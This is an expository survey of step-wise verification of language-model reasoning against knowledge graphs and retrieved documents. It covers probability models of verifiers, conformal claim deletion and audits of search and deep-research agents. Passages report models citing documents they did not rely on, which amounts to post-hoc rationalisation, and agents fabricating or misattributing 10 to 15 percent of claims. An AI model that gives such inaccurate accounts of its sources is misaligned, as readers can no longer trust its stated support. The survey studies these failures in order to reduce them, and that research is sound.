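# Checking each step of a language model's reasoning against a knowledge source, compared with generating the whole path at once

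## What it means to check a reasoning step against a knowledge source

Language models usually answer a complicated question by first writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Checking this reasoning against a knowledge source means comparing the steps with information outside the model, such as a database of facts or a set of retrieved documents. A system can check each step before the model continues, or let the model write all its reasoning without interruption. The practical questions are whether checking every step leaves fewer unsupported claims in the reasoning, and how much extra time and computation it takes.

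A language model can reach a correct answer through a false reasoning step. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked a model where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. The model wrote that Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. Scoring only the answer would miss the false birthplace, which would mislead anyone who relied on the reasoning. When the researchers let the model write only paths that exist in their database, it gave Mobile as both the birthplace and the answer.

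### Triples, steps and paths

A knowledge graph is a database of facts that links entities by named relations. Each fact is a triple of entity, relation and entity, such as (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile). Freebase, the open graph used in many of this field's experiments, holds around 126 million triples, according to *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024). Following one link is called a hop. In an example from that paper, finding Justin Bieber's brother takes two hops, from Justin to his father, Jeremy Bieber, and from Jeremy to his other son, Jaxon. For questions answered from ordinary text, a hop is one fact that the answer depends on.

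A reasoning path is the ordered sequence of steps from question to answer. *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a step as a pair (r, e), a relation and the entity it leads to. A path is a starting entity e₀ followed by steps (r₁, e₁), (r₂, e₂) and so on, and it is valid if the knowledge graph contains the triple (eₖ₋₁, rₖ, eₖ) for every k, so one invented link makes the whole path invalid. Russell's path had a single step, and it is invalid because the graph does not contain (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Tampa).

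The same idea applies to documents. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) requires each step to correspond to one triple whose two entities and relation are all explicitly supported by the passages supplied with the question. Limiting each step to one fact matters because a sentence with three claims may be right about only two of them, and a yes-or-no verdict can't show that.

A "structured source" can be anything from a curated graph like Freebase to triples that a language model has just extracted from retrieved text. To check their training and test questions, Kwon and colleagues prompt a model to extract triples from the passages, run up to two more rounds to find any it missed, and merge different names for the same thing ("USA" and "United States"). Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, extract triples from the question, the documents and the model's own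 reasoning, then compare the three sets.

When triples are extracted from text, the extracting model may misread a passage, and its mistake then looks like a mistake in the reasoning. A curated graph has fixed facts, but somebody still has to translate the model's sentences into the graph's vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues matched each sentence to the most similar triple and counted a factual error if the match scored below 0.7. When they compared the results with two human experts' judgements of 100 responses, the procedure had recognised about 84% of the sound paths and wrongly rejected the rest. A finding that the source supports a step therefore always depends on the matching procedure as well as on the source's accuracy.

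### Five properties of a step

Suppose a model is asked which US state Russell comes from and writes the step "Russell was born in Mobile". Whether that step has each of five properties depends on its context.

| Property | The step has it if | The step lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | the graph contains the triple | the graph holds no birthplace for Russell |
| True | Russell was in fact born in Mobile | the graph and the step share the same mistake |
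| Relevant to the question | the question concerns Russell's origins | the question concerns Russell's first team |
| Following from earlier steps | the path has already arrived at Russell | the path so far concerns somebody else |
| Used by the model | replacing Mobile with Tampa changes the answer | the answer stays "Alabama" whatever city the step names |

A grounded step is one that the chosen source supports. It can still be false, because the source may contain errors, and a step that goes beyond the source can still be right. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates output that contradicts the source from output that adds something the source lacks. Its example of an addition is an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that the manuscript was finished in 1797. The date may well be accurate, but it can't be checked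 against the source. A checker that reports only "not found" doesn't distinguish such additions from contradictions. GraphRail, the system that Jeon and colleagues built, instead labels a claim as a conflict if the documents give a different value, and as unsupported if they give none.

Checking that a step is relevant to the question is harder than checking that it appears in the knowledge source. Luo and colleagues report a failure on the question of which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents. Their system followed links from Bligh to a government position and from the position to its jurisdiction, and answered "Queensland". The reference answer is the electoral district of South Brisbane. The system could only write links that exist in Freebase, but the path it wrote led to the jurisdiction of Bligh's office instead of her seat.

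Looking up each step on its own also doesn't show whether it follows from earlier ones. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish two criteria for this. Validity is whether the step follows logically from what came before. If Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, a step that puts his death in 1965 is invalid. Coherence is whether the earlier steps have supplied what the new one needs, so "next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained where 42 came from. Nguyen and colleagues produced incoherent paths by shuffling the triples of good ones. Each fact stayed accurate, and language models were worse at judging these paths than paths with false facts or paths borrowed from other questions.

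Even correct triples in the right order can fail to prove the conclusion drawn from them. Luo and colleagues give an example of a reasoning path in which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie, and suggest that Alice could therefore be Charlie's mother. But both triples could also be correct if Alice were Charlie's stepmother.

The last property, use, concerns the model's own computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose testing it by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. Russell's Tampa step looks like a failure of this kind, since the model's answer contradicts it and presumably came from somewhere else. Citations can have the same problem. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a cited document that supports a statement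 from one that the model relied on, and found that the model had not relied on the cited document in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the share at roughly one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia. The two figures come from different experiments, so they do not show a trend. In both studies, a model could reach an answer first and then attach a passage that seemed to fit. Comparing the statement with the passage cannot reveal this, because the passage may still support the statement.

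The word "faithful" causes confusion because papers define it differently. Luo and colleagues call reasoning faithful if its path exists in the graph. Nguyen and colleagues also require it to be coherent and to reach the correct answer. Nwadike and colleagues require it to reflect what the model relied on. Percentages of "faithful" reasoning from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

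### When the check happens

The methods differ in what happens to "Tampa". In whole-path generation, the model writes the whole path from question to answer with no outside check, so Tampa stays in the path. In after-the-fact verification, a checker examines the finished path and then keeps, ranks, revises or rejects it. In step-wise verification, the checker examines the Tampa step as soon as the model proposes it, and the model has to try again before it can continue. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing any token (a word or part of a word) that would leave the set of paths in the graph, so Tampa never appears.

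The timing of checks matters most on longer reasoning paths. Jeon and colleagues point out that an early unsupported claim can influence later searches and conclusions. A checker that runs only at the end has to handle all the later steps that relied on that claim. But a step-wise system has to make many verdicts per question, and any of them can be wrong.

In SAFE, for example, a generating model proposes one step at a time. A verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether a step has support, receives the question, the passages and the steps so far. It returns a label, a diagnosis of any fault and guidance for fixing it. If the label is "valid", the step joins the path. Otherwise the generator revises it, with at most three retries. The path can have up to ten steps.

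FiDeLiS also proceeds step by step, but it draws its candidate steps from the graph, so whether a link exists is largely settled before verification begins. A language model then judges whether the new step follows logically from the previous ones (the local check) and whether the path now suffices to answer the question (the global check). If the path suffices, the search stops. "Step-wise verification" can thus mean a comparison with the source, a language model's opinion about the logic, or a mixture of the two. An improvement attributed to verification may come from any of these.

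### Question sets and measures

Most of the experiments use one or more of five public question sets. Freebase is the knowledge source for two of them, and Wikipedia text is the source for the other three.

- WebQSP contains real questions collected through Google's search suggestions, each with a formal query against Freebase, as *GRAIL* (2025) describes. Luo and colleagues tested on 1,628 of them.
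- CWQ, short for Complex WebQuestions, extends WebQSP with harder questions that take several hops. Its test portion has 3,531.
- HotpotQA contains questions of one or two hops that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia. Partial evidence is enough to answer some of them, a weakness that *Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024) mentions.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions and supplies the evidence for each as triples, according to *ConRAG* (2026). The longest need up to five steps, by the description in *IterCOMP* (2026).
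- MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built it by chaining single-hop questions so that each depends on the answer to another, which makes shortcuts harder.

Some measures score only the answer. A hit means a correct answer appears among the model's predictions. Exact match requires the answer to have the same wording as the reference, while F1 gives partial credit. Because exact match can penalize a correct answer for its phrasing, Kwon and colleagues also have a language model judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing.

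Other measures apply to the path. The validity ratio of Sui and colleagues is the share of the model's steps that exist in the graph. The faithful reasoning ratio of Luo and colleagues is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model's path exists in the graph.

These two ratios can differ widely. A three-step path with one invented link has a validity ratio of two thirds, but if its answer is correct, the faithful reasoning ratio counts it as a failure. The faithful reasoning ratio leaves out paths with wrong answers, so a model could invent any number of links on the questions it gets wrong without lowering its score. Neither ratio measures relevance, so the Anna Bligh path has a perfect validity ratio.

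### Why a correct answer is weak evidence of a grounded path

Answer accuracy does not reliably show whether a model's reasoning steps are grounded in the knowledge source, although it is easy to compute and nearly every paper reports it. The clearest evidence comes from Luo and colleagues' comparison on CWQ. When they removed the constraint that kept paths inside the graph, the hit rate hardly changed, but the faithful reasoning ratio fell from 100% to 48.1%, meaning that more than half of the correct answers came with a path that did not exist in the graph. On WebQSP, removing the constraint lowered both figures, so accuracy reflects grounding on some question sets but not on others. The model was a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the gap may be quite different in larger models.

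Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern with documents when they tested Search-R1, a system that alternates between reasoning and searching, on 500 questions from each of three sets. Among the correct answers, the reasoning was free of errors in 80.4% of cases on HotpotQA, 44.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 56.3% on MuSiQue. The MuSiQue figure is based on about 56 answers, because the system got only 11.2% of those questions right. The main errors among correct answers were claims with no evidence behind them and claims that misread an irrelevant document. The error count also includes faults other than missing support, such as breaking the question down wrongly, but these were rare among correct answers.

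A model can reach a correct answer without a sound reasoning path because it may have learned the answer in training, or because the question reveals it. Reference answers can also be wrong. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) lists a WebQSP question that asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, but the official answer is a year, 2005. Another question asks who is president of Peru now, and the official answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A model that follows a current and accurate source would lose marks on the second question.

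Kwon and colleagues searched for a supported path to the reference answer for every question in the three Wikipedia sets. Among the validation questions, they found no such path for about 3% of HotpotQA, 7% of 2WikiMultihopQA and 14% of MuSiQue. The passages may contain some of these paths, but the model that extracted the triples missed them. For the remaining questions, a model can match the reference answer only by taking at least one step that the passages do not support.

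## What probability theory predicts about checking steps

A longer path gives a model more chances to write something that the source does not support. If each step is valid with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps in a path are valid with probability pⁿ. Researchers have measured a validity ratio of 0.67 for unchecked reasoning. If p is 0.67, about 45% of two-step paths and 30% of three-step paths would contain no invalid step.

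*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies the same formula to correct answers. This also assumes that a single bad step always makes the answer wrong, which the JaMarcus Russell example contradicts. The calculations here therefore cover only whether a path is valid.

### Retries with a perfect verifier

Suppose a verifier makes no mistakes, the model can try as often as it needs, and each step has a probability p = 0.67 of being valid. A system that checks only finished paths throws away the whole path if any step is invalid. To get a valid three-step path, it needs on average 1/p³, or about 3.3, attempts, which is about 10 generated steps. A system that checks each step retries only the invalid step, so it needs about 4.5 generated steps. For a path of n steps, the two systems generate n/pⁿ and n/p steps on average, or roughly 550 and 15 for a ten-step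 path.

Both systems end up with a fully valid path, so in this simple case checking earlier saves work without making the reasoning better grounded. That changes if attempts are limited, for example to 12 generated steps per question. A system that generates four complete three-step paths fails to find a valid one 24% of the time, while a system that gets four tries at each of the three steps fails about 3.5% of the time. For this reason alone, step-wise checking may produce more valid paths in an experiment that gives both methods the same budget.

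### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Real verifiers miss some invalid steps and refuse some valid ones. Let s be the verifier's recall, the share of invalid steps that it rejects, and let f be its false rejection rate, the share of valid steps that it rejects. On any one try, the chance of an invalid step getting through is (1 − p)(1 − s), and the chance of a valid step getting through is p(1 − f). The invalid share of accepted steps is therefore:

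(1 − p)(1 − s) / [(1 − p)(1 − s) + p(1 − f)]

The table applies this formula with p = 0.67 and f = 0.1, assuming unlimited retries.

| Verifier | Invalid share of accepted steps | Three-step paths fully valid | Ten-step paths fully valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 30% | 2% |
| Recall 0.6 | 18% | 55% | 14% |
| Recall 0.9 | 5% | 85% | 59% |

Even the better verifier leaves an invalid step in about four of every ten long paths. Its false rejections do much less harm. Doubling f to 0.2 raises the invalid share only from 5.2% to 5.8%, because the model can propose another step. But if the knowledge graph lacks a correct triple, the verifier will reject that step every time the model proposes it.

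A whole-path system that uses the same verifier and accepts a path only when every step passes reaches the same percentages, but it generates more steps. For a three-step path at the higher recall, it generates about 12 steps, compared with about 5 for step-by-step checking.

More attempts can't raise these percentages either. Iyengar (2026) proves a matching result for complete answers in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate rises towards a ceiling equal to the share of accepted answers that are correct. The gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it can be large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, made many attempts at competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. At least one attempt was correct for 98% of problems, but choosing the most common answer got only about 43% right.

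### When errors depend on each other

Some questions are harder than others, so errors tend to cluster. Suppose p is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.44 for the other half. The average is still 0.67, but 41% of three-step paths are now valid instead of 30%, because most of the valid paths come from the easy questions. The hard questions need more retries, so the average number of steps needed doubles from 10 to about 20 when whole paths are checked, but rises only from 4.5 to about 5 when each step is checked.

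The formula pⁿ can underestimate success on long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on chains of tasks involving software services, where later tasks depend on earlier ones. If errors were independent, the agents' success rates on single tasks would imply that they complete 41.4% of 20-task chains, but they completed 74.4%. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since it did not recheck every intermediate result.

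However, assuming that retries are independent overestimates how often they succeed, because a model that fails a question once often fails it again. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, according to Iyengar. If tries were independent, ten of them would solve 96% of the problems at least once. The measured share is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

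Verifiers share mistakes too. In Iyengar's analysis, a third of the wrong answers to one set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote among judges can make an accepted answer less likely to be correct, if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

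An early error can also cause later ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9% on steps that follow an error, against 3.1% on steps that follow a correct step. That difference alone doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since a hard problem can also produce a run of errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) offers more direct evidence. A model carried out a long task accurately for longer when researchers removed older turns, including past mistakes, from the text it could see. The shorter text may itself have helped, but the result fits the idea that models build on their own mistakes. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

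Step-wise checking could therefore prevent more invalid steps than it catches, because later steps don't build on the errors it detects. The advantage should be greatest over methods that revise a finished draft. It may be smaller for newer models, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when models think at length before answering. That finding comes from simple lookups and sums, so it may not apply to reasoning with a knowledge graph.

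### Why later attempts deserve more suspicion

The risk that a weak verifier accepts something wrong grows with each retry. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains this with a probability model in which 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. A language model gets 87% of its attempts right on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct solution and rejects 75% of wrong ones.

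With these values, an accepted first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, an accepted second attempt 42%, and an accepted third attempt 58%. The error rate rises even though the verifier is no worse than before, because a task whose earlier attempts were rejected is probably hard, and most solutions to hard tasks are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They let models retry until their code passed the standard tests, then ran more thorough tests to find incorrect code that had passed. If the harm from a wrong solution is four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even with free computation. In their theoretical model, when the harm was ten times the benefit, almost every language model did best by making no attempts. For some weaker models, code that passed the standard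 tests was still less reliable than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could make them as reliable.

Testing code is different from looking up triples, but the argument applies to both as long as some questions are harder than others and the verifier sometimes accepts mistakes. The argument suggests trusting a reasoning step less if the verifier accepted it only after several rejections. A limit like SAFE's three retries per step reduces the risk of accepting a mistake, especially if the system leaves the question unanswered when the retries run out.

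### Valid steps that lead nowhere

The formulas above treat all valid steps as equally useful. But a search for Justin Bieber's brother could take a valid step from Bieber to his birthplace and find no sibling there. The system then has to go back or return a valid path that doesn't answer the question.

Even without dead ends, choosing one valid step at a time gives paths different probabilities than generating whole paths and rejecting the invalid ones. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and exactly one of them must be 1. Rejecting invalid sequences leaves 001, 010 and 100 equally likely. If the model instead chooses each digit from those that can still lead to a valid sequence, it starts with 1 half the time, and the rest must then be 00. So 100 comes up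 half the time, and the other two sequences a quarter of the time each. The distortion can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), one of 17 strings that should be equally likely comes up half the time.

The same distortion can occur in reasoning paths. The model may assign a high probability to a first step that has only one continuation in the graph, but a very low probability to that continuation. Whole-path rejection would rarely return this path, whereas step-wise selection makes the model complete it once it has taken the first step. Both methods return only valid paths, but they may return different answers. A system could therefore improve the grounding of its reasoning and still answer fewer questions correctly.

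*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the exact correction, which is to weight each candidate step by the probability that a path continuing from it will end up valid. In the three-digit example, two of the four paths that start with 0 are valid, but only one of the four that start with 1 is, so the system should choose 0 twice as often. For real reasoning paths, computing these probabilities requires looking ahead through a huge number of continuations.

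Systems can estimate the probabilities instead, but then small errors build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the estimates are perfect, step-by-step selection can take exponentially less computation than rejecting whole outputs. It also gives a case where the estimate is slightly too high after one particular choice. The mixture of outputs then differs from the correct one, and this error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the output's length until it is large.

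Their remedy is backtracking. At each point the system may undo its last step instead of adding another, with a probability that depends on the same estimates. They prove that this stops the errors from building up, provided the estimates stay within a fixed factor of the true values and the system can check finished outputs exactly. The computation grows roughly with the square of the output's length, which is more than simple step-wise selection needs but far less than whole-path rejection can require. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) reports that backtracking produced more distinct correct test cases for a program than the alternatives did with the same number of queries.

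### Guaranteeing an error rate by deleting claims

A system can make an answer reliable enough by deleting doubtful claims instead of retrying. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They split an answer into separate claims and score each one, for example by how many of five alternative answers from the same model contain it. They label the claims in a set of calibration answers as right or wrong, and for each answer they find the lowest cutoff score that removes every wrong claim. With 50 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the system uses the 46th lowest cutoff and deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

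On average, at least 90% of new answers will then contain no wrong claims, provided the new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. This holds however poor the scores are, because the system deletes more claims when the scores are worse, and an answer with no claims left counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. To raise the share of fully correct biographies from about 25% to 80%, they had to delete around half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, a gain of about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims. A similar gain on MATH problems required deleting about 10%.

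Deleting claims individually can break a chain of reasoning, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each remaining claim to follow from the question, established knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o maps the dependencies between claims, and the system keeps a claim only if it also keeps all the claims it depends on. On MATH problems, the method reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims.

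Even so, only 64% of the error-free outputs at that target contained a correct final answer. The filtered reasoning was also a useful starting point for another attempt. With a stricter 95% target, asking the model to fill in the gaps reduced its error rate from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% when the researchers had filtered the claims individually.

*Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) reports that most earlier conformal methods for knowledge graphs covered single triples instead of whole paths. The guarantee that single triples provide for a whole path weakens as the path grows. If each of three triples has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the path contains an error can be as high as 15%.

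Rehman and Yeh (2026) found much heavier losses when they applied claim deletion to answers based on up to three rounds of document retrieval (*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). They scored each claim by its similarity to a retrieved document and by that document's similarity to the question. The table gives their results for HotpotQA.

| Model | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
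|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 89% | 68% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 61% | 32% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 22% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 52% | 28% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 11% | 5% | 78% |

At the 95% target, the system with GPT-4o-mini gave empty answers to about eight in nine questions, and 22% of its non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim. It met the target because empty answers counted as fully supported. Across the three question sets that Rehman and Yeh tested, between 4% and 31% of claims were kept at the 95% target. They used only 60 questions from each set, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Similarity is a crude test of support, and a better score might have kept more correct claims.

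The guarantee can fail when the calibration data differ from the data the method is applied to. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the method on claims from GPT-4 and then applied it to answers from a smaller model. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on MATH problems. It also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data raised the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

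## How often unchecked reasoning contains unsupported steps

The validity ratio of 0.67 in the calculations above comes from RoG, a question-answering system for knowledge graphs. Luo, Li and colleagues described RoG in *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023). They built it by training Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Freebase and on questions from WebQSP and CWQ.

In RoG, the model first writes three plans, each a sequence of relations without any entities. For the question about Justin Bieber's brother, a plan could be "child of" followed by "has son". A search program then starts at the entity in the question and collects every path in the graph that follows a plan. Finally, the model reads these paths and answers. Nothing checks a plan while the model is writing it, so RoG's planning is a form of whole-path generation.

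Sui and colleagues found that 67% of the steps RoG generated for WebQSP questions were valid. The other 33% were malformed or did not exist in the graph. The paths were short, since about two thirds of WebQSP questions need one hop and the rest need two. RoG's training had also taught it Freebase's relation names, so a model without that training would probably write fewer valid steps.

### What happens to RoG's invalid plans

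The invalid steps do not become evidence for the answer, because RoG's search returns a path only if the graph contains every link in it. A plan with an invented relation returns nothing, so the 33% describes only the model's proposals.

A bad plan does harm by leaving the model with less evidence. If all three plans fail, the model has to answer from memory. When Luo and colleagues removed the planning stage, so that the model saw no paths, its F1 score fell from 70.8 to 49.7 on WebQSP and from 56.2 to 33.8 on CWQ.

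Many valid paths lead to wrong answers, which a check for invented links alone would miss. In another test, the researchers skipped the last stage and treated the endpoint of every retrieved path as an answer. None of the paths contained invented links, but on average only 47% of these answers were correct on WebQSP and 19% on CWQ.

Unsupported claims can also appear in the last stage, because nothing checks the model's explanation. When asked for the time zone in Louisiana, RoG correctly answered Central, but its explanation placed Louisiana inside Alexandria, a city in Louisiana, and claimed that the United States is in the Central Time Zone. The first mistake may come from how RoG presents its evidence. Its search can follow relations backwards, as in a path from Walt Disney through "parents" to his daughter Sharon, and the model has to work out the direction of the relation.

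### Correct answers and faulty reasoning in older models

RoG's plans have to use the graph's own vocabulary, but Nguyen and colleagues audited ordinary chains of thought, which don't. They gave six language models questions that need at least two hops, 1,421 from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another question set based on Freebase. Using the matching procedure described earlier, they counted the reasoning as faithful only if it formed a coherent path in Freebase to the correct answer.

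The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for four of the models.

| Model | CWQ: answer | CWQ: reasoning | GrailQA: answer | GrailQA: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

Averaged across the six models, the reasoning score was about 16 points below the answer score on both question sets. Faithful reasoning has to end in a correct answer, so dividing the reasoning score by the answer score roughly estimates the share of correct answers that had a sound path. On CWQ, that share was about three quarters for ChatGPT but a little over a third for Vicuna. On GrailQA, it was less than a fifth even for ChatGPT.

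These figures probably make the reasoning look worse than it was, because the matching procedure rejects some sound paths. Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that Freebase was complete, so they counted a true step as an error if Freebase lacked the fact.

An example from the RoG paper shows how a reasonable step can fail such a test. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. ChatGPT named the St. Louis Cardinals and correctly said that they played at Sportsman's Park that season. Luo and colleagues present this as a hallucination because the reference answer is Busch Stadium. The only stadiums in the paths that RoG retrieved were Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, so the paths did not support ChatGPT's claim.

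Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap between answers and reasoning widens as models get larger. Their GrailQA results support this, as the gap ranged from 11.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model to 19.5 for ChatGPT. On CWQ, however, ChatGPT had the second-smallest gap of the six models. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Types of error in a search agent

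The figures given above for the search agent Search-R1 come from a more recent audit by Jeon and colleagues, which also sorted the errors by type. A language model suggested labels for the 1,500 runs, and human evaluators used those labels as a guide when judging the runs. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

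Each run falls into one category. The figures are percentages of all runs.

| Result | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 45.2 | 17.4 | 6.2 |
| Claim with no evidence | 13.0 | 14.8 | 21.6 |
| Claim wrongly drawn from an irrelevant document | 14.8 | 38.4 | 33.8 |
| Faulty reasoning despite having the right document | 6.8 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Repeated failed searches | 3.0 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
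| Question broken down wrongly | 5.0 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| Garbled output | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Nearly correct, but failed when extracting the answer | 9.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

The rows for claims with no evidence and claims drawn from irrelevant documents add up to 55% of runs on MuSiQue, 53% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 28% on HotpotQA. Many of the remaining runs failed for reasons that checking against the source would not address, such as a badly divided question, so the 6.2% for MuSiQue does not mean that 94% of runs contained an unsupported claim.

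The share of error-free runs also depends heavily on how many questions the agent can answer. Judging by the percentages, every error-free run ended in a correct answer, and Search-R1 answered only 11.2% of MuSiQue questions correctly. A better search engine might raise the error-free share considerably, even if no steps were checked.

Looking only at correct answers removes most of this effect, but the two kinds of unsupported claim still appeared in about 16% of correct answers on HotpotQA, 51% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 40% on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, most of these claims had no evidence, whereas on 2WikiMultihopQA the agent more often attributed a claim to an irrelevant document.

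Errors were more common on the question sets where Search-R1 took more steps, as expected from the probability argument. It averaged 2.6 steps on HotpotQA and about 3.5 on both 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. But the number of steps can't fully explain the difference, because 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue had very different shares of error-free reasoning paths.

These results show how common unsupported claims are, but not whether step-wise checking would remove them. When a verifier rejects a claim, the agent still lacks the supporting document. It might search again and find it, make a different unsupported claim, or give up. Checking could also reduce accuracy. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a strict verifier would reject reasoning behind about half of the correct answers, and the agent would lose those answers unless it found support for them. Measuring these effects requires an experiment that runs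 the same agent with and without checks.

### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents carry out long series of searches and often write a report at the end. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks. These models were among the strongest available in 2025.

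The researchers divided each run into spans, which are stretches of work with a single aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Two language models flagged possible errors, and two human experts then read the whole run and made the final decisions. A span counted as an error only if it contained or relied on a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgement that affected the route to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected did not count.

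Even by this lenient standard, 67.7% of all runs and 36.9% of successful runs contained at least one error. Stronger models, then, still sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. The 36.9% is not directly comparable with the Search-R1 figures because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ.

Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with these gaps failed less often than runs with some rarer faults, such as omitting a necessary check or settling too early on one candidate. Removing unsupported steps could therefore improve the reasoning a good deal while adding few correct answers.

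Wang and colleagues also compared error rates at different stages. Retrieval took up many spans but had a relatively low error rate. The rate was much higher when agents chose between candidates or wrote the final answer. A system that can run only a few checks might do best to run them at those two stages.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, evaluated individual claims instead of whole runs. They tested five commercial agents and an open-source one from Salesforce, and split the agents' visible notes and final reports into single claims. An automatic checker compared each claim in a report with the documents it cited, and each claim in the notes with everything the agent had retrieved.

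The researchers called a claim misattributed if the cited documents did not support it but another retrieved document did, and fabricated if nothing supported it. The table gives the percentage of each agent's claims in each category.

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 22.1 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 22.8 |
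| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 32.0 |

The fabricated column is the closer measure of unsupported steps, because a misattributed claim still has support somewhere in the retrieved documents. Rates of 10% to 15% can add up to many claims. Two annotators who checked 20 other runs by hand labeled about 8,800 claims, actions and parts of questions, or about 440 per run.

The rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 questions because two other agents had performed especially badly on them, and they altered the other 25 so that they had no correct answer. The checker was right 95.2% of the time on one standard fact-checking test and 87.3% on another, so small differences between agents may be due to its errors.

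An agent can avoid some false claims by declining to answer, but it may also leave answerable questions unanswered. The Salesforce agent recognised 80% of the altered questions as unanswerable, while Gemini recognised none. But the Salesforce agent also failed to answer any of the 25 comparable questions that had answers. A low rate of fabricated answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the agent attempted.

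### Whether early errors spread

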